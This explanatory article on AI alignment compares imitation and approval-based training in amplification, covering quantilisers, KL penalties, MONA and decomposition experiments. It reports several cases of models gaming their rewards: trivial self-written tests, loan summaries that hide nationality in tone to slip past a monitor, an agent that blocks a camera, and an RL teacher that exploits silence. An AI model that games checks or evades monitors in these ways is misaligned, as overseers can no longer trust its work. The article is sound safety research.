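If a system picks at random from the fraction q of an imitator's plans that the overseer rates highest, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the imitator's. Suppose one in 10,000 of an imitator's transit plans hides a fault that costs the city $10 million, an average of $1,000 per plan. With q = 0.01, the system's average cost is at most $100,000 per plan, and it reaches that figure only if every faulty plan ranks in the top 1 per cent. The bound doesn't depend on the overseer's ratings, so it holds even if the overseer is easy to fool.

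Taking the best of N samples from the imitator gives a similar guarantee. An answer can win only if it appears among the samples, so its chance of winning is at most N times its probability in a single sample. This explains why the simulated search in the earlier cipher example went wrong. After 22 rounds it had made 4.2 million guesses, so a bad answer with a one in ten million chance per guess could win up to 42 per cent of the time, and it won 34 per cent of the time.

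MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy does better than a quantiliser under the same limit on harm. Developers who know only that the imitator's average harm is low can't rule out that all of it comes from the answer a rival strategy favours most. The announcement also addresses the objection that a system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. If the imitator would hardly ever do that, a quantiliser is unlikely to do it either.

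Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee requires a limit on the benefits that the ratings leave out. Suppose most of an imitator's plans do slight unrated harm, but one in a thousand brings an unrated benefit large enough to offset the harm from the rest. The imitator looks harmless on average, yet a quantiliser may drop the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones. If unrated harms have a limit but unrated benefits don't, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than quantilisation. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

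*When to use quantilization* argues that an AI's actions can have astronomical benefits or harms, so for fully general tasks only imitation is safe in theory. However, imitation, including the kind that breaks human reasoning into parts, produces systems that think faster than people but not better.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with faulty scoring rules. In a pinball game, for example, a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. In all three games, reinforcement learning did well on the faulty score but badly on the true score, and quantilisers did better on the true score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

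One difficulty is a shortage of good examples. Carey trained quantilisers to copy the best recorded games, but the top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one contributor still called quantiliser training an open problem.

MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, which matters for amplification. If each of 13 answers in a tree comes from the top tenth, a particular combination of answers can become up to 10¹³ times as likely. The limit on harm also loosens during training if M learns to copy its own best tenth in each round. It rises tenfold each round, reaching a millionfold after six. Developers could avoid this by training M on the overseer's unselected answers and quantilising only the final output. This would keep a known limit on harm relative to imitation, but would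 produce only answers that the imitator already gives occasionally.

### Charging M for moving away from the imitator

Developers of language models usually rely on a softer limit, a *KL penalty*, which they subtract from the rating:

maximise average rating − β × KL(M‖imitator)

This is the same KL divergence that favoured the robot that always dropped its blocks, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the imitator. The best M multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by e^(rating/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the transit example, the overseer rates the misleading answer B one point above the honest answer A. If the imitator gives B in 1 per cent of cases, M gives it in 2.7 per cent of cases when β = 1 and in 99.6 per cent when β = 0.1.

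Developers can also set a fixed limit on the divergence. This is still weaker than quantilisation, because it restricts an average over all of M's answers rather than the rise in any single answer's probability. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 never diverges from the imitator by more than ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The table compares it with a model whose only restriction is the same 4.6-nat limit.

| How often the imitator gives a bad answer | Highest rate with q = 0.01 | Highest rate with a KL limit of 4.6 nats |
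|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |

A KL limit still rules out anything the imitator would never do, because the divergence would be infinite. But trained imitators give almost every answer some probability.

### What an unsure imitator allows

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this last problem could make the KL penalty fail in advanced systems. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, also made the argument that imitators are probably safe. The two positions are compatible because the danger here comes from a reward-seeking model that starts from the imitator.

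Part of the trouble is that training an imitator keeps KL(human‖imitator) small, while developers care about KL(M‖human). The training measure penalises the imitator for missing things people do, but hardly at all for occasionally doing things they never do. Suppose the imitator and M both take some action one time in a thousand that a human never takes, and otherwise match the human. Then KL(human‖imitator) is only 0.001 and KL(M‖imitator) is zero, but KL(M‖human) is infinite.

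An imitator that reasons well must also remain uncertain in new situations, because it can't rule out behaviour it has had no chance to observe. Cohen and colleagues prove a result about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and favours short ones. For any program that predicts the human well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then pursues the highest reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the addition takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the longer program about a billionth as much weight as the shorter one. M can therefore switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 21 nats, with almost no penalty afterwards.

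More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extremely slowly as data is added. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Amplification makes the problem more pressing, since every round is meant to make M answer larger questions than any it has seen.

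They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a model trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Over a whole conversation, it could diverge from ordinary Mixtral by at most 10 nats in one setting and 20 in another.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program that scored the replies gave empty ones a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish this silence, and continuing it took little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy only part of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated ordinary Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat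 version's 89 per cent of the time, and better than the 10-nat version's 85 per cent of the time.

A divergence allowance of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern certain if the imitator produces it once in 22,026 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Mixtral therefore produced silent teachers more often than real conversations do, and reinforcement learning exploited the difference. In longer conversations, the same total allowance produced silence at least as often, so a low average divergence per word gives little reassurance.

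The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof relies on reward-maximising plans having short descriptions, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The ideal imitator is also far beyond any real system. Still, the penalty did not prevent behaviour that was clearly worse than the imitator's.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of the human's behaviour that is still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help.

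If the true explanation of the human's behaviour is among those the pessimistic imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the human. If the human would never take an action, M can't take it under any finite limit. The system should also ask for help less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite total over unlimited time. It therefore can't keep asking at a steady rate forever, even at 1 per cent.

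This would restore most of the protection that an uncertain imitator loses. But the developers would need people on call, and M would lose some of the unusual strategies that could make it better than people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of different models might approximate one, but they hesitate to rely on that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

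### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that distance from an imitator is an indirect measure of danger, because a harmful change in behaviour can be smaller than a harmless one. Their method at Google DeepMind, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, instead limits how far ahead training can reward a plan.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every later reward it leads to. MONA trains the model to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

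r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. M can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Trivial tests earn a reward of 0.09 and thorough ones 0.10, but the program later earns 1.0 with trivial tests and only 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the AI on the total rewards, 1.09 and 0.70, so it learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on only the rewards for the tests, so the AI learns to write thorough ones. This works as long as the overseer rates trivial tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't spot the trick.

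### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods in three environments with the same rewards, changing only how far ahead the training looked.

The first was a programming task much like the example. A Gemini model wrote ten tests from a description of the problem, and another model rated them for correctness but not for how much they covered. Gemini then wrote code and earned more reward the more of its own tests the code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Trained with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did much better on a separate set of good tests.

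In the second environment, Gemini summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had biased the data so that the rewarded decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught Gemini to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Gemini described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The monitor did not detect this, but Gemini's performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else. With MONA, swapping the nationalities made little difference, and Gemini scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

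The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. It was supposed to push in one box, after which a camera would detect the box and end the game. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. MONA also corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera every time.

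### The exploits that fit into one step

MONA works against exploits that need at least two steps, because it removes the reward an early step would get for setting up a later one. But the AI can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, since approval for that step is part of its objective. In the programming task, the AI sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer for each test. MONA also can't prevent the AI from flattering a user.

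Approval-based amplification has always limited the reward to a single answer, so MONA's results support that part of its design. They don't address Hubinger's main worry, because the misleading transit answer earns its higher rating in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For a transit plan, this might mean approving the route, the budget and the safety case separately, with no reward for how an earlier part influences the verdict on a later one.

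An overseer's approval of a single step can depend on the long plan that step begins. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Lindner about an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest. The overseer may approve because the book seems likely to sell well, without noticing that it is heading towards propaganda for AI. The AI then receives a reward for starting a plan whose ending the overseer misjudged.

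Lindner also acknowledged that the programming result depended on the rater having some preference for thorough tests. If the rater scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA's training wouldn't push the model away from trivial ones. Lindner argued that a real human would likewise find ten identical tests odd, even without working out what they were for.

Systems trained with MONA perform somewhat worse, because they can't learn from distant results and so will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose exploits developers could still find and fix.

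MONA can still do better than imitation. If the approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, an agent trained with MONA earns at least as much reward as that expert. It can choose a better action than the expert would whenever the expert could make good use of the result, while an imitator would copy the expert's action.

### Where the approval comes from

An exploit can return if the overseer sees what an action leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and basing the approval on that copy's decision. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality, though nobody had trained the copy to cooperate.

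The more closely approval follows actual results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval is safest when the overseer considers only whether an action would help them finish the task personally, which rules out plans they could judge but not carry out. Asking more capable advisers allows more plans, but advisers in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and recommend the summary without mentioning the trick. Amplification also relies on advisers, so the overseer has to ask whether an answer is good, not just whether it will score well.

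Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from a trained model, which is closer than perfect approval to what developers would have in practice. In data from the original experiments, the agent exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never did so and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with the predictions of simple models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

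That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that MONA is safe with imperfect approval. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the exploit back.

### Putting the exploit into words

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found a way to remove some of the single-step exploits that MONA leaves. Their system searches for reward by changing a model's written instructions instead of its parameters. A second language model reads the first one's attempts and their scores, then proposes better instructions. The system keeps the instructions that score well and repeats the process.

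In one test, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned this distinction but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning, whereas the optimised instructions stated it plainly. Across three such tests, instructions that often led to cheating described the cheating more consistently than did the reasoning of models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

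Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the offending passages. Cheating fell and true performance rose, although the measured reward dropped. An overseer could do the same editing by hand. The search for approval would then stay in text that people can read, and M's parameters would remain as imitation had set them.

However, the researchers chose exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, where they expected instructions to be easier to monitor. In the main experiment, they also told the editing model which exploit to remove. The method loses some of reinforcement learning's performance, since not every skill can be written as instructions. Editing also won't help if overseers can't recognise an exploit even when it is described in plain words.

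### Limiting what M can say

Developers can also restrict the answers themselves. Saunders suggested automatic checks that discard anything outside a class of answers known to be safe. In a debate, for example, each move might have to come from a library of sentences that people wrote in advance, or be a single quotation from a human text. M could then be optimised strongly for approval, but it couldn't invent a sentence to exploit the judge.

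Limiting M to a fixed library of sentences keeps much of imitation's safety if the set of possible answers is small enough to check in full. But as M combines more sentences, the number of possible answers soon grows too large to check, as it did with the phrases shown to low-bandwidth overseers. A selection of true sentences can also mislead. For example, M might accurately quote an engineer's report on the cost of a tram but leave out the page about its brakes. A fixed library also excludes the new ideas that made approval attractive.

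Saunders's looser version uses a sceptical human judge who quickly rejects anything they don't understand. A model trained to imitate the judge would also reject answers unlike those in its training data. This would allow more answers than a library would, but it depends on the model recognising unfamiliar answers. Saunders had no detailed account of how it would work and thought it might fail in some obvious way.

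For agents that act in the world, the equivalent is a list of permitted actions. As Farquhar and colleagues note, a program that manages a data centre can work within fixed safety limits. Developers can also stop an agent from permanently deleting files. But on an ordinary computer, an agent can usually reach the same result in many ways, so a list that blocks every harmful route is hard to write.

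### Imitating first, then seeking approval

In Hubinger's hybrid, developers would train one model by imitation to approximate HCH, then freeze it and use it as a judge. Only a second model would then be trained to maximise the judge's approval. Developers could also use the frozen judge to decide debates between two models.

The second model can find answers that no human in the tree would have thought of. But its best answer is whatever the judge rates highest, so Hubinger's argument that we know what the optimum looks like no longer applies to the hybrid.

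A frozen judge is still vulnerable. In MONA's loan experiment, the fixed copy of Gemini had no incentive to help with the exploit, yet reinforcement learning found a tone of writing that influenced it. A judge trained to imitate humans may be especially unreliable on strange answers, since those humans never rated anything like them. The frozen judge also won't improve as the second model finds its weaknesses.

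In another of Hubinger's variants, M infers a reward from the overseer's behaviour and then maximises it. M would gain nothing by seeking a judge's approval, because nobody rates its answers. However, it could still exploit any mistake in the inferred reward, and M's optimum would no longer be HCH.

A more cautious hybrid would have the frozen judge choose among a limited number of the imitator's answers, without training M on the choice. With 100 candidates, a bad answer could become at most 100 times as likely as from the imitator alone, even if the judge always preferred it. But to find an answer that the imitator gives only once in a million attempts, the developers would need about a million candidates, and a bad answer could then become up to about a million times as likely.

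## What have experiments with decomposition and the two training signals found?

Nobody appears to have trained the same decomposed system both by imitation and for approval and compared how safe the results were. One researcher planned a study close to this in 2019, but the funding ran out first. Others have trained models on decomposed tasks since 2018 and measured the models' accuracy and the human effort required. The experiments from before 2025 are dated because their models were far weaker than today's, but they are still the closest anyone has come to testing amplification as its developers described it.

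### Five puzzles and a scripted overseer (2018)

Christiano and colleagues ran their 2018 experiments on puzzles that a short program can split into easier questions. In one, M receives a table showing where each of 64 items moves in a shuffle, and must work out where an item ends up after dozens of repeats of that shuffle.

A script took the human overseer's place. To find item 7's position after ten shuffles, it queried one copy of M for the item's position after five. If the reply was 23, it queried another copy for where an item at position 23 would be after five more, and used the second reply as the answer. M was then trained to give the same answer in a single call. The script could look up the result of a single shuffle, but it never had access to the whole table.

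| Puzzle | How the script splits a question | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Variables defined from other variables | ask for the values of the other two, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Sum of all values that match a pattern with blanks | fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Finding the label of a group of linked points | ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
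| Shortest path between two points | ask for the first step, then ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on the true answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at most a modest slowdown, though it took about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of true answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of calls to the script shown in the table, because a second model soon learned to predict how the script would split a question. This was the most promising result, because those calls would take up human time in a real application.

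M was always a little less accurate than the team it was copying, and the team was a little less accurate on long questions than M was on short ones, because it needed several replies to all be correct. If M were right 98 per cent of the time about two shuffles and copied the team without adding errors, it would be right 96 per cent of the time about four shuffles, but only 72 per cent of the time about 32. In practice M became accurate enough on short questions to learn the long ones. The researchers also built the team from an average of recent versions of M, and early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

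In the shortest-path puzzle, the script included a small search. To find the first step from one point towards another, it took one candidate from M and a second either from M or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It checked that both candidates were next to the starting point, used M to estimate how far each was from the destination, and returned the closer one. M was trained only by imitation, but its answers could improve because the script kept the better of two candidates, much as in Christiano's scheme for copying a search. This search was harmless because M's distance estimates were built up from links that the script could check.

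The experiments measured accuracy on puzzles with known answers. They compared imitation with training on the correct answers, not with training for approval. No human judged the answers, so the experiments did not test whether a persuasive wrong answer could mislead a judge. Christiano and colleagues added that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

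### A comparison that ran out of money (2019–2020)

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, set out to compare the two variants when the overseer makes mistakes. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to take the supervised learning code from the 2018 experiments and adapt it to reinforcement learning. He would then make the overseer fail some of the time and see how this affected the failure rate of the whole system.

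Möhn wanted to know when amplification reduces an overseer's failures and when it multiplies them. If it multiplies them, developers would need *reliability amplification*, extra steps to make the team fail less often, such as having several copies of M vote.

In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Möhn reported the first results, which came from a very small model trained by imitation on easy versions of the puzzles. The one encouraging finding was that the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer's team that trained it. The other results either confirmed that he had understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes, which he was glad to have found before running more expensive experiments.

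A student can beat its teacher in this way if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose the overseer gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a different wrong answer each time it fails. The wrong answers have no pattern for M to learn, so M can learn the rule behind the right ones and apply it every time. But if the overseer falls for the same bad argument whenever it comes up, an imitator will learn to make the same mistake. The encouraging result is therefore weak evidence about the overseer failures that worried Dai.

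Möhn never published the comparison with reinforcement learning. He analysed how to convert the code, but left the field in March 2020. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) explains that he had nine months of funding from Christiano, spent part of it studying the basics of machine learning, and then failed to get grants from two other funds.

### What it costs to put people in the tree

In the 2019 emails with Dai, Saunders gave a practical reason for using approval in experiments with human participants: the trees can be smaller. This matters because people are more expensive than scripts. Researchers can also use experts who know the whole tree, as Ought did in its reading-comprehension experiments.

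For example, suppose each person asks three subquestions and the tree has three levels below the top. Producing one answer takes 40 people, and if each spends fifteen minutes, a single training example takes ten hours of work. If the task is to judge an answer, an expert who has read the whole text could point out the one disputed claim at each level. Four people, one per level, could then check those claims in a total of one hour of work.

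The cost of trials has probably affected which variant researchers tested on people. It has no bearing on which variant is safer.

### Summarising whole books (2021)

The closest thing to a large test of amplification with real people is OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Christiano helped manage the project, and OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) calls it the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

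Reading one book took a person more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour. Wu and colleagues therefore had a program cut each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised about ten of those summaries at a time, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. This usually took three levels above the passages. People who supervised a summary at any level read only the text or summaries the model had been given. Each task took them less than a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole book.

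The researchers used both training signals, one after the other. People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. People then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to maximise the reward model's score. The reward for each summary depended only on that summary, so the training was myopic, as in approval-based amplification.

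The project differed from amplification in other ways. A fixed program did all the splitting, so nobody had to learn how to decompose anything. The researchers also did not distil the tree into a single model that summarises a book in one call.

### Imitation and approval on the same passages

Wu and colleagues compared the two signals on the first passages of each book, using a model with 6 billion parameters and the same trained workers. Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time. A comparison took about 1.8 minutes, because workers compared three summaries of a passage in one sitting. The hours below are calculated from these times.

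| Training data | Human time | Quality of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,080 hours | about equal to the next row |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | about equal to the row above |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,170 hours | clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | clearly better than the row above |

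Once the model had passed a certain level of quality, comparisons were more useful than demonstrations, even though a comparison gives the model at most one *bit* of information (the answer to a yes-or-no question) and a written summary may contain thousands. Further demonstrations added less and less, while comparisons still showed which of the model's own attempts were better. Every model trained on comparisons had started as an imitator, so the experiment supports using approval after imitation but is not evidence for using approval alone.

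In this comparison, people judged the quality of the summaries. The results are evidence about efficiency, but they don't show whether the extra approval came with more misleading summaries.

### How errors built up towards the whole book

Wu and colleagues tested the models' complete summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 per cent. According to OpenAI, a 6 is similar to the average score for summaries written by people, and the model's average was much lower.

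At this size, the models trained by reinforcement learning also did significantly better than those trained only by imitation. The gap was smaller for the models with 6 billion parameters. But the reinforcement learning models were trained on much more data, so the comparison on single passages is fairer.

Ratings for whole-book summaries were much lower than ratings for any single step, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. If every step kept 90 per cent of the important points, a summary made in four steps would keep only 66 per cent of them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

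The people rating the next level up couldn't have caught this mistake, because they saw only the lower summaries. The researchers asked them to judge a summary against its input rather than the book, so one that repeated the marriage proposal would score well. Imitation had the same weakness, because people who wrote higher-level summaries also worked from the model's lower ones. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original text and use the lower summaries as help, but their models couldn't read enough text at once. In amplification as Christiano described it, the overseer could have asked another copy of M why the character wanted a hand.

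Training higher up the tree was also difficult. Models that trained only on the first dozen or so tasks of each book did about as well as models that trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers never found out why. They did find that people agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which made the training signal noisier towards the top. Each round of training also changed the lower summaries, so the inputs at higher levels kept differing from those the model had trained on.

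### Summaries that began with "reflects"

When Wu and colleagues started each round of reinforcement learning from the previous reinforcement-trained model, the model at some point came to strongly favour summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". They decided to restart every round from the latest imitator instead, and used a KL penalty to keep the model close to it. The habit was harmless, but it bears on safety because it shows that reinforcement learning can drift towards a formula that scores well, even when people supervise small pieces of the task.

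The study didn't test whether reinforcement learning made wrong summaries more convincing, as Wen and colleagues later found for answers about shorter texts. This was a risk, because the people who gave approval during training hadn't read the books. In one summary of Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a reinforcement-trained model wrote that a crash killed a girl who in fact survives it. People who had read the novel gave the summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy and 2 overall. A rater who saw only the lower-level summaries it was based on might have had no reason to doubt it.

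### Imitating decomposed reasoning first, then reinforcing it (2026)

By 2026 researchers were combining the two stages in models that do their own decomposing. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on *tool use*, in which a model completes a request by calling other programs. If an airline customer asks for a refund, for example, the model has to look up the booking, check the rules and issue the payment. On long requests, the Qwen3 models they studied wrote a lot of reasoning but seldom broke the request into parts.

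The imitation stage resembles imitative amplification, with the model in the overseer's place.

1. The model sees a request together with the correct sequence of tool calls, and splits the request into subtasks.
2. It works through each subtask and writes down its reasoning.
3. A program joins the pieces into one continuous line of reasoning, and discards the result if the calls don't match the correct ones.
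4. The model trains to write that reasoning when it sees only the request.

After training the model on 40,000 such examples, the researchers applied reinforcement learning on another 5,000, rewarding calls that matched the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model completed correctly on two standard tests.

| Training | Long tool-use conversations | Retail and airline customer service |
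|---|---|---|
| none | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| reinforcement learning only | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| imitation only | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| imitation, then adjusted reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Imitation accounted for most of the improvement on long conversations, and reinforcement learning accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement on customer service. Reinforcement learning alone helped little, and it made performance on long conversations worse. The model hardly ever decomposed a request unprompted, so the reward had little decomposition to reinforce.

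After imitation, the model had the opposite problem. Its attempts were so alike that they often earned identical rewards, so none beat the baseline and training had nothing to reinforce. The adjusted version in the last row deals with this by making words the model was unsure about more likely in those cases. It also restored some of the reflection that imitation had suppressed. Kim and colleagues found a similar loss of doubt in self-distillation.

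The gains depended heavily on knowing the correct calls in advance. When Xu and colleagues withheld the correct calls and the worked examples, the model split requests successfully 74 per cent of the time instead of 93 per cent, and its customer-service score was 20.3 per cent, lower than with no training. When a stronger model supplied the calls, the score was 29.6 per cent, about the same as with no training. Amplification is meant for tasks where nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so these lower figures may better indicate how well it would work.

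D-CORE measured only accuracy. Its reward came from a program that compared tool calls, and no person or model gave approval, so the experiment doesn't show how either stage would behave with an overseer who can be fooled.

### How much each stage adds

How much imitation and reinforcement learning each contribute varies greatly from task to task. *RLiD* (2026) tested agents that choose each action from a menu, without decomposing anything. It trained small Qwen2.5 models to copy the choices that a newer model made in its successful attempts, then applied reinforcement learning. In a simulated household, imitation alone brought the small models to between 99 and 100 per cent on new tasks, which left no room for reinforcement learning to improve them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the small models reached about 76 per cent after 150 rounds of reinforcement learning. Without imitation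 first, reaching that level took about 1,000 rounds.

On an arithmetic puzzle, the student trained by imitation got 69.3 per cent right, while its teacher got 67.4 per cent. The student could outperform its teacher because it copied only successful attempts, as in the filtered imitation discussed earlier.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to split questions through reinforcement learning alone, without imitation, because good examples of decomposition are expensive to collect. The model earns a reward for using the right format and for subquestions that help a second model reach the correct answer. This is close to Saunders's idea of rewarding M for useful subquestions, except that usefulness is measured against a known answer. The researchers expected this to make reward hacking less likely.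 An overseer in approval-based amplification would have to judge usefulness without that answer.
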